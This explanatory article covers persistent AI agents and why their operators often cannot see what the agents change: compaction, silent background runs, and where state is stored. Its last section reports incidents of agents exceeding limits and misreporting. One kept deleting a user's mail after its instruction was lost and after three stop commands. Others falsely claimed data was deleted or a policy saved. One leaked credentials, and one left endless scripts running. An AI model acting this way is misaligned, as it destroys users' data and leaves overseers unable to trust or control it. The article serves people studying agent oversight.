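# What a persistent AI agent does and what its operator can see

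## Persistent agents and what their operators normally see

A persistent agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and whose behaviour depends on state it keeps from earlier sessions. Examples include coding assistants that remember a repository's conventions for weeks, personal assistants that manage a mailbox, and support agents that handle one customer's case across many conversations. Such an agent need not run all the time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it by the fact that something it stored earlier can shape or even authorise its next action. In one of the paper's examples, a saved credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse.

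An agent's operator is the person or team responsible for what it does, such as the user of a personal assistant or the staff of the company that deploys a support agent. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent product, and it may hold records that the operator cannot read. Operators give work to an agent so that they do not have to watch it, and some of that work happens at night or during meetings. The agent can therefore act on a message that no person has opened, and it can change a calendar, a payment or its own notes hours before anyone looks. Whether the operator finds out depends heavily on the software around the model.

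### How a run works

A persistent agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model itself keeps nothing between calls. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes it as a stateless engine that an agent embeds in a persistent loop. The harness is the software that supplies this loop, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and stores its state. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes the harness as the scaffolding between a language model and a working agent.

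*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the steps of a run from the open-source code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and reports the same core design in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents. The harness first combines standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far into an input for the model. The model answers with plain text or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as which file to read. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This loop can repeat dozens of times for a single message. The run ends when the model answers without calling a tool, and the user gets that last answer.

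The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in at one step. When a long session outgrows it, the harness replaces the history with a summary or a selection and continues from there, which is called compaction. The full transcript may still be stored, but the model no longer receives it. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history (a token is a word or part of one) would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for every query. So agents keep the old summary, and the next compaction summarises that summary.

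Compaction loses details. In a test of Anthropic's compaction service, the same researchers put 15,000 items into the context, told the service that the only later questions would be whether a given item was in the set, and got answers little better than guesses. An exact list is about the hardest thing to preserve in a summary, so the result should not be taken as typical of compaction, but invoice numbers and due dates are exact items too. Compaction also means that an operator who reads the stored transcript may be reading text that the model no longer had when it acted.

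Persistent state is everything that survives the session and can shape later behaviour: memories, task lists, schedules, permissions, credentials and standing instructions. Memory is the part that the agent writes and later retrieves as information. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that some harnesses have no persistence, some hold state only during a session, and some save it to files or databases. The harness described in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) puts memory into the system prompt at the start, next to the safety and policy rules, so the model receives the agent's earlier notes in the same way as the rules it is supposed to obey.

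OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that became popular in early 2026, stores most of its state in plain files, which makes it easy to follow how state carries over from one session to the next. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the version of 24 January 2026. When a session starts, the harness loads files that hold the agent's behavioural instructions, a description of its owner, its long-term memory and its background tasks. The agent can edit these files with its ordinary file tools while it works. In some configurations, a language model also decides, before a compaction, which parts of the session to keep in long-term memory. The next session starts from the updated files, and none of these steps requires a request from the operator.

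### Foreground and background runs

A foreground run starts with a message from the operator. She knows when it began and what she asked for, and she is waiting for the answer. She usually receives a chat message, perhaps after a few signs of progress.

A timer or an event starts a background run. OpenClaw calls its timed runs heartbeats. According to its documentation, a heartbeat fires every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some login methods) and runs in the same session as the ordinary conversation. The model receives a prompt, sent as a user message, that tells it to follow a checklist and to reply with a fixed all-clear phrase if nothing needs attention. The harness drops that reply, along with up to 300 characters of accompanying text. The chat history hides both the prompt and the all-clear, though the stored transcript can keep them. Zhang and colleagues add that the chat window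 does not show the tool calls made during the run, or their results. When the harness drops the reply, the operator can't tell from the chat that the agent ran, even if it went through the whole inbox and edited a file.

OpenClaw's documentation gives "none" as the default for outside delivery, so the heartbeat runs but sends no messages, not even alerts, to WhatsApp, Telegram or any other channel until the operator names one. It also suggests this setting for people who want only internal state updates. In a later version, OpenClaw also lets the model end a heartbeat with a structured response that turns notification on or off, so the model that did the work determines whether the operator is notified.

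Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, works similarly. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes scheduled turns that show no typing indicator or progress messages while they run and may end without a message. Requests for approval and failures stay visible. This is a sensible compromise, but the operator may not find out when the agent has succeeded at something she would not have wanted.

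There are good reasons for background runs to stay quiet. OpenClaw's stated aim is to raise what matters without spamming the user, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) includes deliberate restraint among the abilities a competent assistant must have. The difficulty is that a background run usually reports when something needs attention, which is different from reporting when something has changed.

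In an invented example, a small firm has an office agent that handles mail, calendar and invoices, and the office manager is its operator. The agent runs every 30 minutes, day and night, and makes 15 tool calls each time, which comes to 48 runs and 720 calls a day. Thirty of those calls change something outside the agent, by sending mail, moving an appointment or sending an invoice to a customer. Six write to memory, and the other 684 only read.

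| The office agent's day | Number |
|---|---|
| Background runs | 48 |
| Tool calls | 720 |
| Calls that change something outside the agent | 30 |
| Calls that write to memory | 6 |
| Calls that only read | 684 |

Only one call in twenty changes anything, and at least 18 of the 48 runs change nothing outside the agent. On a day when the agent finds no cause for an alert, it still makes 36 changes, and the office manager may receive no message.

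### The visibility gap

The visibility gap consists of the changes an agent makes or prepares that its operator does not learn of in time to act. It includes pending changes, which the agent has proposed or scheduled but have not yet taken effect, and hidden changes, which have taken effect without appearing in the operator's ordinary view. The operator sees a change only if the system records it, some view shows it to her, and she notices it in time.

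Suppose a customer writes at 22:10 that its payment terms are now 60 days instead of 30. The 22:30 run reads the email, writes the new terms to memory and returns the all-clear. A month later, an invoice to that customer passes its thirtieth day, and the agent sends no reminder because it has the note in its context.

For the office manager to notice the edit, something must first have recorded it. A log is a stored, time-stamped list of events, and if the firm's log covers outgoing mail but not writes to memory, she won't find the edit there. If a record does exist, it still has to reach a view she uses. If she works from the chat window, she is unlikely to see a line in a transcript on a server, and Zhang and colleagues remark that users may never inspect the transcript in practice. Finally, she has to read and understand the line while there is still time to act on it, which is harder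 when it sits in a long list of routine entries.

How long the operator has to correct a change depends on what the agent changed. She can stop an email only until it is sent. She has until people start travelling to the meeting to fix a wrong calendar entry, and about a month to fix the note about payment terms. Stopping the agent after the deadline does not give her more time. In *Richard* (2026), a voice-operated system whose background tasks continue after the user hangs up, the user can cancel a task, but cancelling does not undo what the task has already written to outside services.

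An operator sees a change only if all the conditions hold, so better logging alone may not narrow the gap between what the agent does and what the operator sees. Even a perfect record of the 22:30 edit doesn't help the office manager until something brings it to her attention.

This problem is separate from the question of why a model produced a given output, though people sometimes confuse the two. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "explainability" for whether one can understand why a system generated an output, and "visibility" for information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The office manager might know exactly which mail led to the note without knowing why the model mistook a customer's announcement for an agreed change of terms, and she could still correct the note. But even an excellent explanation of the model's reasoning won't help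 her if she never learns that the note exists.

Being unable to stop an agent is a separate problem from being unable to see what it does. Ferreira distinguishes the mandate, a revocable authority to act on someone's behalf, from ownership, which includes the practical power to shut the agent down. Different parties can hold the two, as when a vendor operates an agent under a customer's mandate. The customer might then see every step the agent takes but be unable to shut it down. Stopping an agent may also do harm. Chan and colleagues point to cases where it would set off cascading failures or put the user at a competitive disadvantage. More visibility solves neither problem, but an operator who can stop an agent still needs to know about a change before she has reason to stop the agent because of it.

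### From cockpits to AI agents

The complaint that automation leaves its supervisors uninformed is much older than language models. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, which appeared in print in 1990, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued that the trouble with automation was that it gave the people in charge too little feedback. He disagreed with the common view that automation itself was a major culprit in industrial accidents.

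Norman's main cases come from aviation. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before recovering. On another flight an autopilot kept a leaking aircraft level without alerting the crew, who found the leak only because the second officer was puzzled by a fuel gauge and said so. Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have remarked that he was having to correct more and more. In a third case, which involved no automation, a commuter aircraft crashed in 1979 after its captain, who rarely answered callouts anyway, became incapacitated without the first officer realising.

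Norman's explanation for the missing feedback is that the equipment works without it, so a designer can finish the job and never notice that anything is lacking.

In the two autopilot cases, the autopilot turned the same control wheel that the pilots used, in plain view, but the pilots failed to notice. Norman took part in an informal simulator replay of the fuel leak in which an officer missed the wheel's position despite having read the accident report. This evidence is thin (a few accident reports, a thought experiment and one informal replay), but later human-factors research is consistent with it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a literature review, describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. Norman later attributed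 this to complacency, which supervisors learn from long stretches in which everything works.

Unlike those pilots, the office manager has no wheel to glance at during a silent background run. Norman wanted machines to comment on their own work as a colleague would, but he thought those of 1989 lacked the intelligence. A language model can easily write such a comment, though the harness may then discard it as part of an all-clear message. Norman also admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep people informed without nagging them, and judging by the default settings of today's agents, that problem still seems unsolved.

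In 2024, Chan and colleagues took up the question for AI agents and proposed three measures. Agent identifiers would mark an agent's outputs, so that a bank could tell that a request came from an agent and perhaps whose. Real-time monitoring would check activity and flag or block anything that breaks a rule. Activity logs would record selected inputs and outputs for later investigation. The paper discusses these measures without testing them, and explicitly does not call for their immediate adoption. Much of it concerns what regulators and society need to know. Some of the measures are more useful than others to a single operator. Identifiers mostly inform the other party, and monitoring suits clear violations, but the 60-day note doesn't break any rule. Logs come closest to what the office manager needs, and the paper notes that a record of how an agent manages its memory may help a user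 understand it.

Chan, in a blog post also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, writes that information is not enough to reduce risk without effective ways to act on it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that software agents, unlike human ones, can automatically produce detailed records of their activities, but it says visibility is still limited, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

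The proposals also rely on the deployer, the paper's term for whoever runs the agent and serves it to users. For many operators, that is the provider. The deployer can see an agent's inputs and outputs by default but may choose not to store them, often to protect the customer's privacy. Chan and colleagues cite a "no-logging" arrangement at Google under which logs were kept for 72 hours. A small firm's provider could hold the only complete record of a night's runs, and might delete it after three days.

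## Listing the state an agent keeps and who can read it

An operator who wants to know what her agent changes first needs a list of everything it can change, because otherwise she can't tell whether a log or dashboard leaves anything out. The list should give the location of each piece of persistent state and the people and programs that can read or write it. Making the list takes some work, because vendors tend to describe their data stores on separate pages and change their locations from one version to the next.

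### What belongs on the list

Ding and colleagues argue that a list of an agent's state should include more than its memories. Their survey of 435 works also counts a half-completed purchase and a calendar trigger that is about to fire.

The familiar items on the list come from research on memory. Episodic records hold conversation turns, tool calls and their results, with the times. The agent uses these records to extract facts, such as a customer's address, and preferences, such as the office manager's wish for short replies. The survey separates the two because the model weighs a fact as evidence but applies a preference as a standing instruction. Skills are reusable procedures. The office agent might save the steps it took to chase one late payment and repeat them with the next customer. A bad skill is more dangerous than a bad fact because running it means calling tools.

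The other entries are less like memories. A task list holds open work and deadlines, and an outdated one can lead the agent to resume a cancelled job. Permissions define what the agent may do, and credentials are the passwords and access tokens it uses to do it. Several people or agents can write to shared memory, so one person's entry may affect what the agent does for another. Triggers are the conditions that make the agent act without a prompt. External commitments are the messages, payments and appointments the agent has created in other systems. They are not strictly part of the agent's state, but Ding and colleagues include them because an operator must be able to trace each one to the record that caused it.

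The agent also uses some of these entries to create others. For example, it can save a fact from an email, write a skill based on that fact, and use the skill to send a message under a stored credential. Deleting an item therefore also means finding the copies and other entries made from it. If the office manager removes the note about 60-day payment terms from long-term memory, the terms may survive in that day's notes, in a search index and in a summary of the session.

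The survey's formal scheme treats permissions and credentials as properties of other items. Giving them their own rows seems more practical for an operator, because they are stored in separate places and someone has to open each one to check it.

### Six questions about each item

Ding and colleagues write a piece of state as a record with eight fields, s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩. The value v is the content, τ is the time, and the other six fields cover authority, scope, mutability, provenance, recoverability and actionability. According to their survey, most memory systems represent only the value explicitly.

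An item's authority is whatever permits it to influence an action. The 60-day note came from a customer's email, and nobody at the firm had agreed to the new terms. NVIDIA gives a relevant rule in its description of an example agent: "Context can inform an action, but it cannot authorize one." A note that a colleague prefers Slack may lead that agent to recommend Slack, but sending the message still depends on credentials, tool permissions, runtime policy and the user's approval. The rule also limits how well memory works as a safeguard. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* (November 2026) warns that memory can preserve the context of an approval without enforcing any policy, so a note telling the agent to ask before it sends a large invoice works only as long as the model follows it.

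An item's scope is the users, tasks, tools and times for which it is valid. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a colleague or spouse adding "Jonathan prefers short replies to emails" to Jonathan's memory profile without his knowledge. Even if the entry is true of emails sent to Jonathan, an agent with no record of its scope could send a short reply to a dissatisfied customer who is waiting for a long one.

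Mutability is whether an item can change, and on what timescale. The office's Christmas opening hours should expire in January, but its bank details should stay fixed until a person changes them. An agent that ages all its memories at the same rate will either keep the Christmas hours too long or lose the bank details too soon.

Provenance is the record of where an item came from, when, and how it was changed. OpenClaw stores information about the user in USER.md. Under the November guidance, this file should contain current instructions without dates or status, and each new preference should replace the old one in place. The dated history belongs in the daily notes. This keeps the file short and free of contradictions, but a reader can't tell from a line like "Send invoices as PDF" who asked for that or when.

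The operator judges recoverability by whether she can undo the item and its effects. She can delete the 60-day note in seconds, but the customer will still have gone weeks without a reminder. Restoring an earlier state can also cause new problems. Ding and colleagues describe agents that regenerate a request after a restore in slightly different words, so the outside service treats it as new. The office agent could bill a customer twice this way.

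Actionability describes whether an item is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or an executable commitment. "This customer tends to pay late" is evidence. A scheduled job that emails the customer on day 31 is a commitment, and it runs unless somebody stops it. The survey recommends stricter answers to the other questions for items that lead more directly to action, which also suggests starting the inventory with whatever can send, pay or delete.

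Of the 435 works in the survey, 160 deal with mutability and only 72 with authority. The survey covers a defined scope and does not claim to be complete, so these counts indicate what researchers write about but provide little evidence of how well products behave. The survey also considers the reasonable objection that much agent state is disposable and that a single user with a trusted agent may not need fine-grained controls. Ding and colleagues accept this for short-lived state and insist on the questions only where an agent keeps state that has consequences. An operator can reasonably give a cached web page a single line in the inventory.

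### How readable each kind of storage is

State stored on the operator's own machine can still be hard for her to read. Plain text is easiest, because any text editor opens it. A database such as SQLite, which holds tables in a single file, requires a query tool or a custom viewer, and the viewer may leave out some rows.

A vector store holds numerical encodings of text, which let the agent search by meaning. Most systems also keep the original passages, so the operator can usually read them. It is much harder to predict which passages a question will retrieve, and the operator could read every note without learning which ones the model had when it acted. Encoding may also involve sending the text to another company. OpenClaw uses OpenAI's encodings by default (November 2026), so notes in a local folder can reach OpenAI even if a different company supplies the model.

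Profiles are harder to check, because the agent or provider infers them from past behaviour. Frazier and Joseph give the example of an agent that notices its user goes to the pub after days with more than three hours of meetings, and starts reserving a table. The user may be trying to drink less. Even if the product displays the inference, he has no earlier statement of his own to compare it with.

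Compaction summaries are text, but software produces them for the model, and a chat window seldom shows them. Some providers also withhold the model's reasoning, or return it as an encrypted block that the harness stores and sends back with the next call. The organisation then holds state that it can't read. (Whether readable reasoning would be a faithful account is a separate problem.)

Ding and colleagues also include the model's weights among the places where state can be stored. If someone trains a model further on past conversations, what it learns is spread across an enormous set of numbers, so there is no single line to find and delete. Even the provider can only probe the model with questions to find out what it learned.

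The following table assumes that an organisation runs the harness on its own server and calls a provider's model, and that the user is an employee without access to the server.

| Form of storage | User | Deploying organisation | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text files | Only if someone shares the folder | Yes | The parts that reach the model |
| Database | Only through a screen or command | Yes, with a query tool | The parts that reach the model |
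| Vector store | Only through search | The text, if the store keeps it | The parts that reach the model or the encoding service |
| Profile inferred by the provider | If the product displays it | If the product or contract allows it | Yes |
| Compaction summary | Rarely | Usually, unless the provider encrypts it | Yes |
| Hidden or encrypted reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Changed weights | No | No | Not as separate items |

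If the provider hosts the whole agent, it can read all the state listed in the first three rows, and the organisation can see only what the provider's screens and exports show.

An agent's state is even harder to list when the agent connects to many services. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* considers agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. In one example, a user asks for a physical therapist, and the agent later brings that request into an application for disability accommodations. The brief argues that users can no longer track what such an agent knows or where that knowledge is, and so cannot review or revoke it. This argument is about where the technology is heading and isn't based on measurements of any product, but it is a good reason to include connected services in the inventory.

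### Where current products keep their state

According to OpenClaw's November 2026 documentation, the model remembers only what is saved to disk and "there is no hidden state". OpenClaw's undated *Memory architecture* adds that anyone can inspect and edit every memory surface with a text editor.

This is accurate for the long-term memory file, the user file and the daily notes. But one of OpenClaw's memory tiers, prospective memory, consists of standing intents in SQLite and scheduled jobs. A standing intent is an instruction that waits for an event. OpenClaw's *Standing intents* gives the example of a request to be reminded to check who owns the rollback whenever someone mentions the release candidate. OpenClaw's *How automations work* (October 2026) explains that scheduled jobs and their run history are also in SQLite. SQLite also holds the short-term store from which a background process,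 called dreaming, picks items for long-term memory. A technician with a query tool can read all of this, but it is much less accessible than a text file.

OpenClaw provides lists of an agent's state, but each has gaps. The default list of automations omits disabled jobs. OpenClaw gives this as one reason for creating new jobs enabled, since a disabled job that nobody confirmed would never run, and no explanation would appear. A one-off job is deleted after it succeeds unless the operator asks to keep it, so a job that ran overnight may be missing from the list by morning, although it remains in the run history. The agent's tool for listing standing intents works only for people designated as owners in the configuration. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* (July 2026) places credentials, settings, session transcripts and centrally managed skills outside the workspace folder. It recommends backing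 up the workspace but leaving these other files out. This is sound advice for protecting secrets, but it makes the backup an incomplete inventory of the agent's state.

The dashboard may not show everything an agent stores. A screenshot of OpenClaw's control interface by the software developer Simon Willison shows menu entries for sessions, scheduled jobs, skills, configuration and logs, but none for memory. By November 2026 the interface had a memory section.

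These details change quickly. In April 2026, OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* listed a readable file called jobs.json as the location of scheduled jobs, but by October they were in the database. In July, OpenClaw's *Memory overview* described dreaming, a background process that rewrites long-term memory, as off by default, with its short-term store in a folder beside the notes. By November, dreaming was on by default and the store had moved to SQLite. An operator who listed her agent's state in July and then updated the agent with default settings might now have dreaming running without having it on her list. Another optional feature inferred follow-ups from conversations in a hidden pass. OpenClaw's *Inferred commitments* documented a command for listing them in July, but the November *Memory overview* no longer mentions the feature.

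OpenClaw can import memory from three other agents that also use text files, and its November instructions list where each one keeps them. Codex has a consolidated memory file and a summary in one folder. Claude Code has a separate memory folder for each project, so an operator may have many folders to check. Hermes has a memory file and a user file. This is OpenClaw's account of other companies' products, and it covers only the files OpenClaw imports, so there may be more state elsewhere. Importing leaves the original files in place and puts copies in a searchable folder, not in OpenClaw's main memory file. If an operator deletes a wrong fact from the main file, it could still be in the original files and the imported copies.

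Add-ons can keep their own data. Stanford CS145's *Giving AI Agents a Long Memory* mentions claude-mem, a plugin that runs alongside Claude Code and passively logs observations. An inventory based only on Anthropic's Claude Code documentation would probably omit its logs.

Developers who build their own agents make similar choices. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, part of the documentation for its agent platform, explains that scheduled tasks persist in SQLite and can do anything a user's message can, including sending email and writing to state. NVIDIA's example agent keeps its knowledge of people and projects in Markdown, a plain text format, and uses an SQLite ledger for obligations, priorities and corrections. NVIDIA chose this partly so that the agent's judgements would not turn into labels or read flags in the mailbox. The mailbox stays tidy, but a colleague who opens it can't see that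 the agent has already decided a message needs no attention. (Neither page shows a date.)

All three designs keep at least some of the state that leads to action in a database. OpenClaw and NVIDIA use readable files mainly for facts and preferences. There are exceptions, such as OpenClaw's heartbeat checklist, a text file that steers every background run. Still, an operator who reads only the text files will learn more about the information her agent has than about what it will do.

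### An inventory for the office agent

Suppose the firm's office agent runs on OpenClaw with its default settings as of November 2026. A technician installed it on a server and registered himself as its only owner. The office manager uses the chat window and has no account on the server.

| Item | Location | Who can write it | Who can read it | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | AGENTS.md | Technician, possibly the agent | Technician | The way the agent handles every task |
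| Half-hourly checklist | HEARTBEAT.md | Technician, agent | Technician | Checks of mail, calendar and invoices |
| Long-term memory, with the 60-day note | MEMORY.md | Agent, dreaming process | Technician | A reminder that goes out or doesn't |
| Daily notes | Memory folder | Agent, silent save before compaction | Technician | Nothing directly, but they feed long-term memory |
| Late-payment skill | Skills folder | Technician, agent | Technician | A series of emails to a customer |
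| Scheduled jobs | SQLite database | Technician, agent | Technician, though the default list omits disabled jobs | Any tool call at a set time |
| Standing intents | SQLite database | Technician, through the agent | Technician | A change in the agent's reply when a topic comes up |
| Credentials | Outside the workspace | Technician | Technician | Every email, appointment and invoice |
| Session transcripts | Outside the workspace | Harness | Technician | Nothing directly, but the agent may search them |
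| Compaction summary | Session record | Model | Technician, with some effort | The rest of that session |
| Recurring invoice | Invoicing service | Agent, bookkeeper | Anyone with a login | A bill every month |

The column "who can write it" should list everyone and everything able to write an item, regardless of who is supposed to. OpenClaw's table of tiers lists humans as the only writers of the standing instructions, but in the January 2026 version the agent could edit that file with its ordinary tools. The workspace is only the default folder for those tools, so they can also reach files elsewhere on the machine unless the technician turns on sandboxing, which confines the agent to a restricted area.

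The office manager answers for what the agent does, but she can read only what her login to the invoicing service shows. The technician can read almost everything, but suppose he read the instructions and the checklist on the day he installed them and hasn't looked since. Then nobody reads the long-term memory, the late-payment skill, the scheduled jobs, the standing intents or the recurring invoice, though all of them can cause action. For example, while testing, the technician might have created a standing intent that tells the agent to quote the summer price list whenever a discount comes up. It would still be there in November, and the office manager couldn't see it. The recurring invoice is also easy to overlook because it belongs to the invoicing service, and it would keep billing the customer after the firm had switched the agent off.

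The credentials row lists a file that the technician knows exists, but he can't tell from that how much access it gives the agent. A token he issued for reading the calendar may also allow changes to it, and he would have to check that with the calendar service.

### Whether plain text files solve the problem

The firm has good reasons to choose an agent that keeps its state in text files. Text files need no special viewer, ordinary backup and version-control tools work on them, and the operator can correct a wrong line herself. For an item that somebody has already decided to check, a text file is better than almost anything else in the readability table.

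But the model doesn't always receive everything in its memory files. If a long-term memory file grows too large, OpenClaw leaves it intact on disk and gives the model a truncated copy. The default limits in July 2026 were 20,000 characters for one file and 60,000 for all startup files together. The November version also doesn't automatically load a memory file that OpenClaw's records mark as untrusted. The office manager could open the file, find a correct note about payment terms and assume the agent is using it, even though the model never received it. OpenClaw has commands that show the truncation and list the excluded files, but someone has to run them.

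Reading the stored state is the larger difficulty. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume that users don't routinely inspect it, whether it is in files or databases, because the chat interface doesn't display it and it grows over time. They don't test this assumption on users, but it fits the way people work with these agents. Frazier and Joseph expect that reviewing an agent's memory could become a new kind of personal administration.

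For a small firm, volume may be a weaker excuse for not reading the agent's memory than it sounds. The office agent writes to memory six times a day. At half a minute per entry, the office manager could check a day's entries in three minutes, but a year's worth, about 2,190, would take her more than 18 hours. She could easily fit in the daily check, but nothing in the chat window prompts her to do it.

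## Documented cases of agents acting on state their operators did not see

Several reports published in 2026 describe agents that lost an instruction, claimed to have done work they had not, repeated a mistake for weeks or stored false information from outside. Some operators were watching at the time but could not see what had changed in the text the agent was working from.

### An instruction lost in compaction

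In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to take no action until she said so. According to her account, quoted by Willison, the workflow had gone well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. It then started deleting her mail.

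Yue saw this happen in a chat on her phone. Her screenshot shows the agent's commands, including one labeled a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except what was on a keep list. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. By 6:03 she had told it to stop three times, and it was still running commands. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed all the processes on it, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

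Yue apparently noticed within minutes, because the commands appeared in her chat. Zhang and colleagues write that personal agents normally hide tool activity unless the user chooses to display it, so another user might have found out from the missing mail. But the commands didn't show that the model no longer had Yue's instruction, so she had to work that out from what the agent did.

Her weeks of testing probably couldn't have revealed the problem, because a small inbox doesn't fill the context window. An operator who wants to know whether an agent will keep following a rule like this needs to run a test session long enough for the harness to compact the context at least once.

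It is unclear how much mail Yue lost. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only an attempted deletion. All three rely on what Yue posted. She also made the diagnosis herself and had some doubts about it. Before the incident she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and afterwards she wondered whether she had missed one. If she had, part of the cause was a line in a text file that she could have read.

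Experiments make her explanation plausible. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes almost the same sequence. A user asks for deletion suggestions and adds "Don't act until I tell you to". Compaction drops the restriction and restates the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether compaction causes this failure by itself. Models worked from the full history, from a compacted version that kept the user's limits, or from a compacted version without them. No model overstepped when it had the limits, whether in the full history or the compacted version. Without them, models overstepped at a rate of 87%. The comparison covered four domains where the failure was especially common, so the 87% doesn't show how often it happens in everyday use, but the contrast strongly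 suggests that the failure comes from losing the limits rather than from shortening the history.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured how often summaries drop users' constraints. In 44 real coding sessions, a language model had identified 269 constraints, and about 81% of them survived the next compaction. Instructions about how to work and what not to do, such as "Don't delete anything yet", disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* looked only at side constraints, the restrictions a user adds to a task, and found that at most 28.6% survived in its set of naturally occurring coding examples. The two results differ partly because the 81% includes the description of the task itself, which a summary is unlikely to leave out.

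Asking for a summary that keeps constraints may not be enough to preserve them. In another test in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the task came with three rules against cheating, and the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex still dropped all three rules in 80% of compactions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never dropped all three and lost about half a rule on average. Switching models may therefore change which of an operator's instructions last through a long session, and the settings would not show this.

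After the deletions, Yue's agent admitted that it had violated her instruction and said it had saved a hard rule to memory requiring it to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then execute. A rule in long-term memory should outlast one typed into the chat, which lasts only as long as the summaries include it. But Yue would have to open the memory file to confirm that the agent had written the rule.

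### Reports that did not match the system

Agents sometimes announce changes they have not made. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) documents several examples from a two-week trial in February 2026. Six OpenClaw agents ran on separate virtual machines with persistent memory, email accounts, Discord access and unrestricted use of the command line. Four used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, whom this report calls its operator, but other people could also send it messages. Twenty AI researchers took part and were encouraged to try to break the agents.

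The researchers designed the trial to find failures. They looked for single counterexamples and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They also did not follow OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After much prodding, and with the researcher's approval, it reset its entire local mail setup and announced that the secret was gone. The owner then checked the mailbox on the mail provider's website and found the email still there. The reset had wiped only the local installation, which he had to set up again by hand. Someone who relied on Ash's report would have believed the email had been deleted and might not have known that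 Ash could no longer access its mail.

Another researcher complained that Ash had named him in a public post and demanded that it delete what it knew about him. Ash removed the names from its long-term memory and daily logs and said that "the record is gone". It had changed the files as reported, but the claim was wrong because the conversation was still in the model's context. A second researcher noticed that Ash had acknowledged knowing the man in a private chat. Copies of the 60-day note can similarly remain after the original is gone.

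An agent called Mira had moved a file and listed directories at a researcher's request. When another agent warned it that the requests looked like an attempt to probe the system, Mira announced a "lesson learned" and said it would refuse them from then on. An owner reading the exchange would reasonably think that Mira had changed its policy, but Shapira and colleagues found no entry for the new policy in its memory files, and nothing else that would carry the policy into the next session.

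The researchers found these discrepancies fairly easily because they were looking for them and could inspect the files, mailboxes and servers. An office manager with only a chat window has little reason to doubt a message that a job is done. Shapira and colleagues also point out that a false report becomes a record that people and programs use for later decisions. For example, if an agent wrongly notes that it has cancelled a recurring invoice, a later run may read the note and not check whether the invoice was cancelled.

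### Mistakes repeated in the background

A single oversight can also recur whenever the agent starts a new session. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a November 2026 case from the security vendor NordLayer. A quality assurance engineer had asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's standing instructions were to fetch an access token from a configuration file that also contained production passwords and credentials for two other systems, one of them for human resources. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to the outside company that ran the AI service.

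The persistent state was an ordinary instruction, meant to be helpful. It pointed to the right file but didn't limit the assistant to reading one line. The engineer had asked for a code review, and a finished review would give him no reason to suspect that passwords had left the company. Later, in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the configuration file, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share, which often include passwords). It then admitted leaking secrets into the session's output and advised replacing them.

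NordLayer says its monitoring product, AI Scout, uncovered the incident. The company sells protection against this kind of leak. The article doesn't name the customer or the assistant, so an outsider can't check the story, and it doesn't report that anyone misused the passwords. Still, the leak it describes is technically ordinary, because a hosted model receives whatever its tools read.

The company needed to replace the passwords once they had gone out in the first session, and the nine later sessions did not change that. Faster discovery would have shortened the period of about three weeks when the exposed passwords still worked and nobody knew they needed replacing.

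*Agents of Chaos* also describes problems with background processes. A researcher asked the agent Ash to write a timestamp into its heartbeat checklist and watch the file for staleness. Ash started two scripts that would run forever, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and declared the setup complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that they would waste resources and leave processes that would be hard to stop later. It still left the two existing scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

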